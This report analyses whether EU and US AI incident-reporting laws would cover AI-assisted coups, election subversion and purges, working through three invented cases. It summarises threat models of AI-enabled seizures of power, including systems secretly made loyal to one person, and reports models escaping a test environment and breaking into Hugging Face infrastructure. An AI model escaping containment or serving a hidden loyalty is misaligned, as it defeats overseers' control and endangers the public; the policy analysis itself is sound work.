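# Serious-Incident Reporting Laws and AI-Assisted Attempts to Seize Power

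## What incident-reporting laws require, and three test cases

An incident-reporting law requires a company, or another party well placed to know, to tell a public authority about specified kinds of incidents. Aviation, nuclear power, pharmaceuticals and other hazardous industries have well-established reporting systems. The European Union, through its AI Act, and the US states of California, New York and Illinois have now created similar duties for companies that develop AI. These laws list the harms that count: death, injury, disrupted infrastructure, damaged property and, in the EU alone, breaches of fundamental rights. None of them lists an attempt to seize control of a government. Whether anyone would have to report such an attempt depends on what other harm it causes and how each part of the duty is worded.

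### What reporting is for

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical US industries and distinguished two purposes. Some systems are meant to help engineers and regulators learn how to prevent accidents. Others are meant to hold whoever caused the harm accountable, by letting an authority make them correct it or pay. Few systems do both, because people who expect a fine for a mistake have little reason to report it voluntarily.

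The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, does a lot to learn from incidents. It runs at least eight voluntary programmes for pilots, flight attendants, dispatchers, air traffic controllers, technicians and others, so that whoever notices a problem can report it. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the FAA. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added detail to another 7% that the FAA already had from elsewhere. Wei and Heim also count near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) as incidents.

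The AI laws require companies to report incidents, and New York and Illinois also let members of the public submit reports. Although reporting is compulsory for companies, its aim is still largely to learn. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, California's SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks that lawmakers can use later. Developers hold most of the relevant expertise, so the state asks them to disclose what they know and gives public bodies the means to check it. New York and Illinois can fine companies up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York also exempts the reports from its public records law, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) pointed out, so most of the learning would happen inside government.

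### The six parts of a reporting duty

Any such duty has six parts, and an event can cause great harm yet go unreported because it doesn't meet one of them.

1. The event that triggers the duty. Under the AI Act this is a "serious incident", which means one of four groups of harm: to people's lives or health, to critical infrastructure, to fundamental rights, or to property and the environment. The US states use the term "critical safety incident" for four kinds of event, and their definitions lean on bodily harm and on a "catastrophic risk" of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

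2. The causal link between the AI and the event. The AI Act accepts an indirect link. The Polish daily Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI* gives the example of a person who acts on a faulty output and so causes serious damage. Somebody then has to judge how much the output contributed.

3. The party that must report. In the EU this is mainly the provider, the company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market. The deployer, which uses the system under its own authority, has lesser duties. In the US states it is the frontier developer, which trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Buying an ordinary AI application does not make a business a developer, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes.

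4. What that party must know. An EU provider must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or finds such a link reasonably likely. In New York the clock starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that give it reason to believe so, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A company that never learns what a customer did with its model has nothing to start the clock.

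5. The authority that receives the report. For high-risk AI systems in the EU, such as certain uses in policing, employment or elections, it is the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident happened. For the most capable general-purpose models it is the European Commission's AI Office. New York has created an office called DIGIT inside its Department of Financial Services, while Illinois developers write to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

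6. The deadline. EU providers of high-risk systems have at most 15 days, 10 if someone has died and two in some especially grave situations, and they may send an incomplete first report and add to it later. California allows 15 days. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, with a separate 24-hour warning to the police or another public safety body if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

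Part four matters more than its place in the list suggests. A pilot who hits a goose knows about it, but a model developer sees at most the prompts and outputs, and may not see how someone in a barracks or ministry uses those outputs.

### The laws in December 2026

The AI Act covers providers that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market wherever they are based, including American companies. Most of its rules, along with the enforcement powers of the Commission and the national authorities, have applied since 2 August 2026. But the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as law enforcement and employment, and 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. Reporting on general-purpose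 models has already begun. OpenAI told the AI Office about an episode in July 2026 in which its models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026).

SB 53 has been in force in California since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November. Illinois' SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July, also takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its incident-reporting duty starts then, according to a factsheet from the software distributor Carahsoft. The Illinois duties on safety frameworks and outside audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

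No federal statute overrides the three state laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar states from placing new substantive incident-reporting obligations on AI developers, but one of its two sponsors now wants to let more protective state laws stand. On 2 December, Keith (2026) described the question of federal preemption as still open in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

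### What counts as an attempt to seize power

An attempt to seize power is an effort by a person or small group to take or keep control of a state by breaking the rules that decide who governs, or by removing the people and institutions that could enforce those rules. This working definition is broader than political scientists' concept of a coup, which is better tested.

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, compared 14 earlier studies that disagreed on who can carry out a coup and by what means. They define a coup attempt as an illegal, overt attempt by the armed forces or other elites inside the state "to unseat the sitting executive". The target must be the chief executive, so it was not a coup when Argentine officers forced out President Frondizi's cabinet in 1959 but left him in office. The perpetrators must come from inside the state, which excludes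 the Tanzanian army's removal of Idi Amin in 1979 but includes civilians such as the Senegalese prime minister Mamadou Dia, who tried and failed in 1962. The act must be illegal, so a general's blunt public advice to a Thai prime minister to resign in 2008 does not count. A coup succeeds if its leaders hold power for at least seven days; the Soviet plotters of 1991 held it for three, so their coup failed. Powell and Thyne still update their dataset using this definition.

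Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup attempt sets no minimum number of deaths, and they note that most attempts are bloodless. A law that looks for casualties is therefore poorly suited to detecting them. Powell and Thyne also exclude plots and rumours, partly because the press often misses them and governments have a motive to invent them as a pretext for repression. A rule requiring companies to report suspected plots would face the same difficulty.

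Election subversion usually falls outside this definition. Officials who rig a vote to stay in office are not unseating the executive, and often they work for it. Powell and Thyne excluded 52 candidate events because they were self-coups, in which a sitting leader seizes more power than the constitution allows. Subversion also need not be overt, and it works best if nobody notices it before the votes are counted.

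A purge removes people below the top leader. In December 1964, South Vietnamese military leaders dissolved the High National Council and the provisional legislature and arrested political leaders, but President Phan Khac Suu kept his post, so the episode is not in the dataset. Purges can also be formally lawful, since governments may dismiss officials for many reasons. A purge becomes part of a seizure of power when it removes the people who would refuse an unlawful order.

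### How AI could assist

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the fullest account of AI's possible role in seizing power. It starts from the observation that rulers need soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to carry out policy, and that both can refuse, resign or talk to the press. Sufficiently capable AI could weaken that check, and *AI-Enabled Coups* identifies three factors that would raise the risk.

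The most direct case is an AI workforce loyal to one person. A head of state might replace soldiers or officials with systems that put his instructions first. He could defend this on respectable grounds, since he is the lawful commander-in-chief and somebody has to decide whose orders count. The paper argues that a crisis would make this easier, because rushed deployments get less scrutiny. The second case is hidden loyalty. A company executive with control over automated AI research could have one generation of models build a secret allegiance into the next, until compromised systems end up in the armed forces. The paper acknowledges that in 2025 it would have been very difficult to insert such a loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing. The third case is exclusive access, where a handful of executives or officials might have sole use of superhuman abilities in hacking, weapons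 design, persuasion or strategy. They could then break into military systems or secretly build a force of their own.

Forethought also describes more conventional routes to power, which matter more for existing laws. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. AI could help plotters enter military communications and spread the impression that the takeover has already succeeded, which discourages resistance. It could also help a sitting leader use surveillance and selective prosecution on a scale that human staff could not manage, or replace employees in bodies that exist to check him, such as electoral commissions. These uses are hard to detect because much of the work resembles legal activity such as lobbying. Forethought warns that misuse may only become visible across many sessions, so it wants companies to log usage and review it afterwards.

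The paper described the AI of early 2025 as too limited to give significant help with a coup, and its three factors depend on systems that outperform top human experts. That gap has since narrowed somewhat. Ziosi and her co-writers report that models have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and AI agents carried out the Hugging Face break-in. Armies of loyal machines remain a projection, but the test cases below require much less capable AI.

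### Three invented cases

All three cases are invented, and none includes a death. All four laws cover death in some form, so a case with deaths would be a poor test of where their definitions end.

In the coup case, officers use a general-purpose model, through an ordinary business account, to draft orders, plan arrests and run a cyberattack that cuts the capital's mobile service for 30 hours. They hold ministers for two days, nobody is hurt, and the attempt fails. If the officers meant to unseat the chief executive, Powell and Thyne would count this as a failed coup, and it is bloodless like most of them. It causes one harm of the kind that reporting laws recognise, a disruption of infrastructure, but the disruption is temporary. The case uses a business account because that is the most ordinary form of access. The company that built the model is neither a conspirator nor an obvious witness,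 so the case tests the fourth part of the duty, what the reporting party must know.

In the election case, governing-party officials use two AI systems before a national or statewide election. One is a specialised system that mistakenly removes 40,000 eligible voters from the rolls. The other is a general-purpose model that runs thousands of fake local accounts at the officials' request. The AI Act has different rules for each kind of system. The harm is to rights and the fairness of the election, with no physical damage or blackout. The case includes statewide elections so that it also tests the California, New York and Illinois laws on elections in their own states.

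In the purge case, a new government uses an AI system to score the messages of 200,000 civil servants for loyalty and dismisses 12,000 of them, or 6%. The user is the state itself. The system may work exactly as its operators intend, so there may be no malfunction, and officials could argue that they, not the software, made the dismissals. The causal link is therefore harder to establish here than in the other two cases. This case also needs the least capable AI. Forethought's "AI-Enabled Coups" warns of leaders who replace reluctant officials with AI, whereas this government only needs a program that can identify them.

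## The AI Act's definition of a serious incident: death, infrastructure and property

Of the three invented cases, the coup attempt is the most likely to meet the definition, because it does the most physical damage and the definition mostly concerns harm to people and physical things. Suppose it happens in an EU member state.

For an event to be a serious incident under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, there must be "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system", and it must lead, "directly or indirectly", to one of four results:

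- point (a), "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health";
- point (b), "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure";
- point (c), "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights";
- point (d), "serious harm to property or the environment".

Any one of these is enough. A single death counts without further conditions. Harm to health, property or the environment must be serious, and only disruption of infrastructure must be irreversible as well as serious. The detention of ministers fits most naturally under point (c), because it concerns their rights. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the definition mainly covers harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses.

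### The Commission's draft guidance

The Act leaves several of these words undefined, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported broad industry criticism of the resulting confusion. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is the main official attempt to explain them. The Commission published it with a reporting template on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins (2025), another law firm, expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026.

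That date has passed, and the European Commission doesn't seem to have published a final version. At the end of May 2026, the web page that announced the consultation, *AI Act* (2025), still offered only the draft. Meanwhile, the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties that the draft was meant to explain. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the Omnibus also redirected some providers' reports to the AI Office but left the reporting periods unchanged. Spain's AI supervisory agency has already issued its own guide to reporting serious incidents, which Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides* describes.

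Even a final version of the guidance would not settle what Article 3(49) means. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, expected the guidance to become binding in August 2026, but that overstates its legal force. In a companion document, *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission accepts that its guidelines do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

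The draft also covers only high-risk systems, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) notes, whereas the officers in the coup case use a general-purpose model. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. According to the European Commission, Article 3(49) defines "serious incident" only for AI systems, and the Commission refers model providers to a separate code of practice. The analysis below therefore applies the draft to the coup case by analogy. The draft is still the most detailed official reading of the words that both duties share.

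### "Incident or malfunctioning"

In the coup case, the model does what the officers ask, drafting their orders, organising the arrests and helping to run the cyberattack. The hardest question in the definition is whether this counts as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system, because the rest of the definition applies only if it does.

The European Commission defines a malfunction as any failure of a function to perform as intended. This includes a system falling short of the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation, whether in its intended use or in reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Act does not define "incident". The Commission suggests that it means an unplanned deviation in performance characteristics, but advises against drawing a strict line between the two terms. Its examples of both are misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime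 and unexpected behaviour.

On that reading, a model that follows a plotter's instructions has not had an incident, because its performance did not deviate. The Act's wording gives this view some support, since it refers to an incident *of* an AI system, and a coup is something that officers carry out with an AI system among their tools. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definitions many governments use as a benchmark, counts harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of AI, but Article 3(49) has no counterpart to "use". There is also a practical worry that if every crime in which somebody consulted a chatbot were an incident, authorities would receive reports about burglaries and tax fraud. The Commission similarly wants to read point (c) narrowly so that authorities don't receive information they have no reason to act on.

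There are also good arguments for counting deliberate misuse as an incident. The drafters would not have needed both words in "incident or malfunctioning" if they meant the same thing. The European Commission observes that the phrase implies a difference, and it contrasts the Act with the EU's rules on medical devices, where a malfunction is one kind of incident. The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, so a successful attack qualifies even if all the attacker's software works perfectly. The Commission also wants the Act's reporting to align with the OECD's framework wherever possible, and under the OECD's wording harmful use is enough to count as an incident. Finally, the Commission describes reporting as an early warning system for harmful patterns, and such a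 system would work poorly if it excluded deliberate harm.

A narrower argument seems more persuasive than either. Suppose the provider states in its documentation that the model will refuse to help attack a telephone network, and the model then helps. The model has fallen short of its stated performance under a kind of misuse that the provider foresaw, which is a malfunction in the Commission's terms. This argument doesn't require treating the coup itself as an incident.

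But this argument gives the more careful company more to report, because a provider that promised nothing about cyberattacks has nothing to fall short of. It also covers only the cyberattack. Drafting an order or a timetable is ordinary office work, and no provider promises that its model will refuse to write a duty roster. Officers who used the model only for the paperwork and the arrests would probably cause no incident on the draft's reading.

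Herbosch and Bastians argue that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face episode under the AI Act, but that future incidents may fall outside the reporting duty. In that episode, OpenAI's models left their test environment, which was plainly unexpected behaviour. In the coup case, by contrast, the behaviour is unexpected only to the provider.

### "Directly or indirectly leads to"

Under the European Commission's legal test for causation, an incident or malfunction causes a harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred, or probably would not have occurred, without it. The link can also be indirect. For example, a system may misread a medical image, leading a doctor who relies on it to make a wrong diagnosis that harms the patient. A credit-scoring system may wrongly mark someone as unreliable, leading a lender to refuse a loan. A recruitment system may discard good candidates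 because of their sex or ethnicity, so that the employer interviews only those who remain.

In each example, the person in the middle trusts a bad output, and nobody wants the harm. Courts in many countries treat another person's free and deliberate act as breaking the chain of causation, and a provider could argue that the officers' decision to attack the network broke it here. But the Act includes the word "indirectly" with no exception for deliberate acts, so a court would have to add one to accept that argument.

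Under the Commission's test, the incident or malfunction must have caused the harm, and the mere presence of AI in the plot is not enough. If the malfunction is the model's failure to refuse, the test depends on what the officers would have done after a refusal. The network would probably have stayed up if they had no hackers of their own, but officers with a competent signals unit might have attacked it anyway. Even then, the phrase "in its concrete form" favours a causal link, because an attack with other tools, at another hour and for another duration would arguably have been a different harm. The provider would have to work this out from the outside, since the officers would be in custody or in hiding.

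The European Commission's draft narrows causation further by limiting it to cases where people use the system for its intended purpose or in reasonably foreseeable misuse, and by excluding harm from "wrong, unexpected use". Article 3(49) contains no such limit. If the Court of Justice accepted it, the coup case would depend on whether the misuse was foreseeable. For the cyberattack it clearly was, since a provider can foresee hacking without foreseeing a coup, and Fernández Ashman et al. mention a large cyberattack with AI agents that Anthropic reported in November 2025. It is less clear whether asking a model to plan the arrest of ministers is "unexpected" in the relevant sense, since a request to schedule several teams at several addresses may look like any other logistics job.

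Fernández Ashman and colleagues also object that the draft assumes one system, one failure and a single line from cause to harm. They point to pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other and raised prices without explicit coordination. They are concerned with AI systems that interact, but a plotter could exploit the same weakness on purpose. If officers used one company's model for the orders, a second company's for the attack code and a third's to run the intrusion, each provider could argue that the outage would have happened without its part.

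### Death or serious harm to health

The European Commission borrowed its fairly low threshold for serious harm to health from guidance on medical devices. Serious harm includes a life-threatening illness or injury, a temporary or permanent impairment of a body structure or function, and any condition that requires or prolongs a hospital stay. Medical or surgical treatment to prevent a life-threatening condition or an impairment also counts, as does psychological disease that keeps someone from significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning.

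In the invented coup case, the ministers go home after two days and nobody is hurt, so point (a) is not met. Detention is frightening, but fear without illness does not meet the threshold. Powell and Thyne found that most coup attempts are bloodless, so the harm with the lowest threshold in the Act is usually absent from them.

The 30-hour outage could also meet point (a), though less obviously, because people use mobile phones to call ambulances. If someone in the capital had a heart attack, could not get through and died, the death would be an indirect result of the attack and would probably satisfy the but-for test. The case as described rules this out, but in a real outage a provider would find it harder to do so, because it would need hospital records that it has no right to see.

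### Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure

The AI Act takes its definition of "critical infrastructure" from Article 2(4) of Directive (EU) 2022/2557, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The directive defines it as an asset, facility, piece of equipment, network or system, or part of one, that is "necessary for the provision of an essential service". An essential service is one that is crucial for vital societal functions, economic activities, public health and safety, or the environment.

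The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2450* (2023) lists essential services. The list, as reproduced on the legal website Springlex (*Article 2 Non-exhaustive list of essential services*), includes public electronic communications networks and the services that run on them. A capital's mobile network is therefore critical infrastructure under any interpretation.

The list covers public administration, but only entities of central governments, so a city hall doesn't count. Article 2(10) of the Directive also excludes the judiciary, parliaments and central banks. A Council of the EU paper describes this limited inclusion as a key element of the final compromise on the Directive. Article 1(6) excludes public administration entities that work in national security, public security, defence or law enforcement, including the armed forces and the police. Even a central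 ministry must meet further criteria, such as having the power to issue decisions that affect people's rights in the cross-border movement of persons, goods, services or capital. A customs ministry easily meets this criterion, but a prime minister's private office might not.

The Directive's definition of public administration covers the customs service but not parliament, the supreme court or the general staff. Officers who used AI to paralyse those three institutions would therefore not be disrupting public administration in the Directive's sense.

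These exclusions may not carry over to the AI Act, which borrows the Directive's definition in Article 2(4) but not its rules on scope. Read alone, "vital societal functions" seems broad enough to include making laws and deciding cases. The European Commission also lists harm to "the exercise of the core function of the State" as a sign of a serious disruption, which would be odd if the definition excluded the state's core institutions. However, the Commission drew up its list of essential services with the exclusions in mind, and Springlex (2023) reproduces a recital (an explanatory paragraph in the preamble) that repeats the exclusion for security, defence and law enforcement. Anyone arguing that the definition covers parliaments would have to persuade a court that the same words mean more in the AI Act than in the Directive. That is possible, since the list of essential services is expressly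 not exhaustive, but a company deciding whether to file a report is unlikely to adopt this reading unprompted.

The Directive mentions the rule of law in Article 2(3), a definition that the AI Act does not use. That article defines an "incident" as an event that disrupts an essential service, or has the potential to disrupt it significantly, "including when it affects the national systems that safeguard the rule of law". If the AI Act had borrowed Article 2(3) as well as Article 2(4), it would be much easier to argue that an AI-assisted coup attempt counts as a serious incident.

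The outage still has to be serious, and it probably is. The European Commission's examples of seriousness are an imminent threat to life or physical safety, the destruction of key infrastructure, and the disruption of social and economic activities. Thirty hours without mobile service in a capital city disrupts social and economic activities, and also obstructs a government trying to find its missing ministers.

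Irreversibility is the obstacle. The Commission's indicators are:

- the disruption requires people to rebuild physical infrastructure, or destroys specialised equipment that is not readily available;
- it contaminates water, soil or air;
- it destroys or corrupts essential records, such as civil registries, that nobody can reliably restore;
- it permanently disables a critical node, such as a power substation, that would take years to repair or replace;
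- it destroys a satellite or other asset in space whose replacement typically takes years.

The coup case fails point (b) because a network that works again after 30 hours has not been irreversibly disrupted. The lost hours never come back, but that is true of every disruption, so counting them would leave the word "irreversible" excluding nothing. A better argument for including the case is that the political effects of an outage can be permanent. The wording of point (b) weighs against this, because "irreversible" describes the disruption of the infrastructure, not what people achieve while it is down.

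The telephone operator would still have to report the outage under NIS2, which requires notification of any significant incident. This includes incidents that cause or could cause severe operational disruption, even if the disruption is reversible. But the operator may not know that an AI model helped write the code used in the attack. The model's provider could find out, but has no duty to report it under point (b).

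The draft is unclear about how the two regimes fit together. In one passage, the European Commission tells providers of high-risk systems to treat an incident reported under NIS2 as a serious incident too, if the disruption is irreversible and an AI system caused it. In another, it says that providers of the AI systems the Act lists as high-risk for infrastructure, such as those for water, electricity and digital networks, have to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because other laws already require reports on disruptions. If the second passage is right, point (b) hardly applies to the systems that run infrastructure. This doesn't directly affect the coup case, since the officers' model is not one of those systems.

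### Serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission considers property damage serious if it leaves the property unfit for its intended purpose. The repair cost is not decisive, though it should exceed 5% of the purchase price. The provider should also consider the property's cultural or historical significance, the effect on people's livelihoods or quality of life, how permanent the damage is, and any knock-on effects.

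Taken literally, this would make a smashed laptop a serious harm. The Commission adds in a footnote that seriousness should generally reflect the scale, scope and monetary value of the harm, which presumably excludes the laptop, but it gives no minimum sum.

In the coup case, engineers restore the network and nothing is left unfit for use. Businesses in the capital lose a day's trade, but lost income is not damage to property in the ordinary sense. The "ripple effects" in the Commission's list are effects of damage, and there is none here. Point (d) is therefore not met either, though it would not be unreasonable for a provider to file a report on these grounds.

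For environmental harm, the Commission relies on other EU laws, under which the relevant factors are whether damage is widespread, long-lasting or reversible. Examples include contamination and the disruption of ecosystems. An attack on telephones doesn't cause such damage, but if the officers had attacked a sewage works and polluted a river, that might count as environmental harm.

The OECD's definition of a serious AI incident is slightly wider here. It covers serious harm to "property, communities or the environment", while Article 3(49) does not mention communities. A capital city that lives through a failed coup is plausibly a harmed community, even if its telephone network keeps working.

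### Changing one fact at a time

The table shows whether a listed harm has occurred in each version of the coup case, assuming that the model's part counts as an incident or malfunction and that the causal link holds.

| Version of the coup case | Death or health (a) | Infrastructure (b) | Property or environment (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | No | No | No |
| A soldier dies of a gunshot wound | Yes | No | No |
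| A soldier spends a night in hospital with a wound | Yes | No | No |
| The outage lasts 30 days, then service returns in full | No | No | Probably not |
| The attack ruins network equipment; the operator has spares | No | Probably not | Probably yes |
| The attack ruins equipment that takes a year to replace | No | Yes | Yes |
| The attack erases the civil registry and its backups | No | Yes | Unclear |
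| The coup succeeds; service returns after 30 hours | No | No | No |

A fatal shooting at a minister's front door changes the answer, but the provider then has to prove a link between the death and the model's failure to refuse a cyberattack. That link is not obvious, though it is plausible if the cyberattack cut off the phones and the soldier's unit could not receive an order to stand down. It is weaker if the model only drew up the timetable that sent the soldier there, since drawing up a timetable is not a malfunction. The death is easy to establish, but it may be the harm least connected to anything the model did wrong.

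When an attack ruins equipment, the Commission's indicator for point (b) is whether replacements are "readily available". The disruption can therefore count as reversible if the operator has good spares. The ruined equipment is still property that nobody can use, so point (d) covers some attacks that point (b) does not. If the equipment takes a year to replace, both points apply, even if engineers reroute calls and the public notices only a 30-hour outage.

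A longer outage makes little difference, because none of the Commission's indicators refers to how long people go without service, except where repairs would take years. Thirty days without mobile phones would almost certainly cause deaths in a large city, and the provider would then have to report because of the deaths.

In the last row, the officers win, dissolve the government and switch the phones back on, and the disruption is just as reversible as when they lose. Whether the coup succeeds is not a criterion in points (a), (b) or (d). According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the Act's definition excludes many harms that are serious by any common-sense reading. Leaving aside the fundamental-rights point, a successful, bloodless coup is one of them.

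## Elections and purges as breaches of fundamental rights in EU law

A seizure of power that causes no injuries or damage can still be a serious incident under point (c) of Article 3(49) of the AI Act, which covers "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". This is the only harm in the European and American laws that requires neither casualties nor damage, and the election and purge cases depend on it almost entirely. It also stays reportable where Article 73 leaves the other three harms in the definition to equivalent EU laws, and it is the only harm that providers of high-risk medical AI have to report under the Act.

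To bring an event under point (c), somebody has to establish four premises:

1. Union law imposes an obligation that applies to the situation.
2. The purpose of that obligation is to protect a fundamental right.
3. Somebody infringed it.
4. An incident or malfunctioning of an AI system led to the infringement, directly or indirectly.

Under point (c), the infringer can be someone other than the AI provider. In the election and purge cases, the obligations mostly bind governments, so a provider would be reporting its customer's breach of the law.

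The words "Union law" exclude violations of the European Convention on Human Rights or a national constitution unless they also infringe an obligation under EU law. Every member state is a party to the Convention, which protects free elections to national legislatures and forbids arbitrary detention. But the EU has not joined it, so a state that violates the Convention does not for that reason alone infringe Union law. The OECD's definition of a serious AI incident is wider. It includes "a serious violation of human rights" as well as serious breaches of applicable law, so an incident can qualify without breaching an EU provision.

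Under Article 1 of the AI Act, in the copy kept by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), the Act's aims include protecting "fundamental rights enshrined in the Charter, including democracy, the rule of law" and the environment. The wording is odd, because no article of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's own bill of rights, grants a right to democracy as such. Still, Article 1 supports the view that a duty to keep elections fair protects fundamental rights in the Act's sense, though it cannot itself create that duty.

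### Striking voters from the rolls

The election case most obviously involves the right to vote, which the Charter protects in two articles. Article 39 lets EU citizens vote in European Parliament elections where they live, on the same conditions as that country's nationals, and requires direct universal suffrage in a free and secret ballot. Article 40 guarantees the same equal treatment in municipal elections. Neither article covers national or regional elections or referendums. Officials whose software wrongly removes 40,000 people from the rolls before a national election therefore infringe neither article.

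Article 51 rules out falling back on the Charter's general rights, such as equality before the law, because it binds member states to the Charter "only when they are implementing Union law". In *Åkerberg Fransson* (2013) the Court of Justice read that phrase fairly broadly, to cover any situation within the scope of Union law, but national law still determines who may vote for a national parliament.

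The Charter does apply when a member state excludes a citizen from European Parliament elections, because the state is then implementing Union law. The Court of Justice held this in 2015 in the case of Thierry Delvigne, a Frenchman who lost his civic rights, and with them his place on the electoral roll, after a murder conviction. The Court upheld his exclusion because French law provided for it and it was proportionate to the crime. A member state whose software removed eligible voters from the roll by mistake could not justify the removal on either ground.

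Municipal elections fall in between. Article 40 is about equal treatment, so a system that wrongly removes Spaniards living in a Belgian town from the roll more often than Belgians infringes it, while one that makes errors at the same rate for everyone probably does not. A provider would also need to know which elections the roll is used for. Many countries use one roll for several elections, so an error that falls outside the Charter's voting rights at a national election falls within them if it remains uncorrected at the next European Parliament election.

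Data-protection law is a better route for the national election. An electoral roll is a file of personal data, and the Court of Justice held in 2022 that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the organisation of elections in a member state. That case concerned filming the vote count in Bulgarian polling stations. The GDPR requires whoever controls personal data to keep it accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct errors without delay. It also restricts decisions that have legal effects and rest solely on automated processing, such as deleting a voter from the roll without an official's review. Under Article 1, one of the GDPR's purposes is to protect fundamental rights.

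The 40,000 deletions satisfy the four premises fairly well if the argument relies on the GDPR instead of the Charter's voting articles. The GDPR's accuracy duty applies even in a national election and is clearly intended to protect fundamental rights, and the European Commission gives misclassification as its first example of an incident or malfunction. Infringement is the hardest premise to establish. The duty requires only reasonable steps, so an electoral office that found the errors and restored the voters within days might not have breached it. Officials who noticed the errors and left them alone because they liked the result would clearly have breached it.

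But the resulting report would be about inaccurate records. The right at issue is the Charter's right to data protection, and the provider doesn't have to explain that the records were used to decide who could vote. According to the European Commission, the market surveillance authority that receives the report must inform the national bodies that enforce EU rules on fundamental rights. These probably include a data-protection authority, but may not include an electoral commission, which enforces national election law.

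### The false local accounts

Thousands of fake accounts posing as local residents on social media do not remove anyone from the voter rolls, but their messages might breach one or more of four other EU rules.

The EU's regulation on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, covers both national and European elections, and protecting Charter rights is one of its aims. Its duties to label advertisements and identify the sponsor apply mainly to businesses that provide advertising services. Hosting an ordinary unpaid post is generally not an advertising service, so these duties largely do not cover posts from free accounts posing as neighbours. The limits on targeting apply more widely because they bind whoever controls the personal data. If the officials used profiles of voters' political opinions to decide who saw which message, they would probably infringe those limits.

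The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to elections and to fundamental rights. The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok under the Act in December 2024 over the Romanian presidential election. In that case the infringement would be the platform's failure to assess or reduce the risk. The model did not lead to that failure, because the platform would have failed in its duty before the first false account appeared.

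The AI Act's own prohibitions are a third possibility. The first of the nine listed by the European Commission, on "harmful AI-based manipulation and deception", has applied since February 2025. It covers deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A voter who stays at home because forty neighbours appear to have said the polling station is closed has made a distorted decision. It is less clear that a lost vote counts as significant harm, because the recital that explains the ban mentions "in particular" harm to physical and psychological health and to financial interests. The words "in particular" do not rule out other harms, so a court might include a lost vote.

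The most promising rule is a modest disclosure duty. Since 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency*, deployers who use AI to generate text that informs the public on matters of public interest have had to disclose that AI generated it. An unlabelled post about a closed polling station plausibly breaches this duty. A post that only complains about an opposition candidate is less clearly meant to inform the public, and there is an exception for text that a human has reviewed and takes editorial responsibility for. It is also debatable whether the duty protects a fundamental right. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the purpose of these rules as preventing deception, which is close to the Charter's freedom to receive information but not the same.

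Even if one of these routes establishes an infringement, the provider would probably have something to report only if it had promised that the model would refuse to run covert political campaigns, because the model wrote what the officials asked for. The same reasoning applies to the cyberattack in the coup case. The false accounts are therefore a doubtful case under point (c), though the same officials' work on the rolls is a fairly strong one.

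### Scoring civil servants for loyalty

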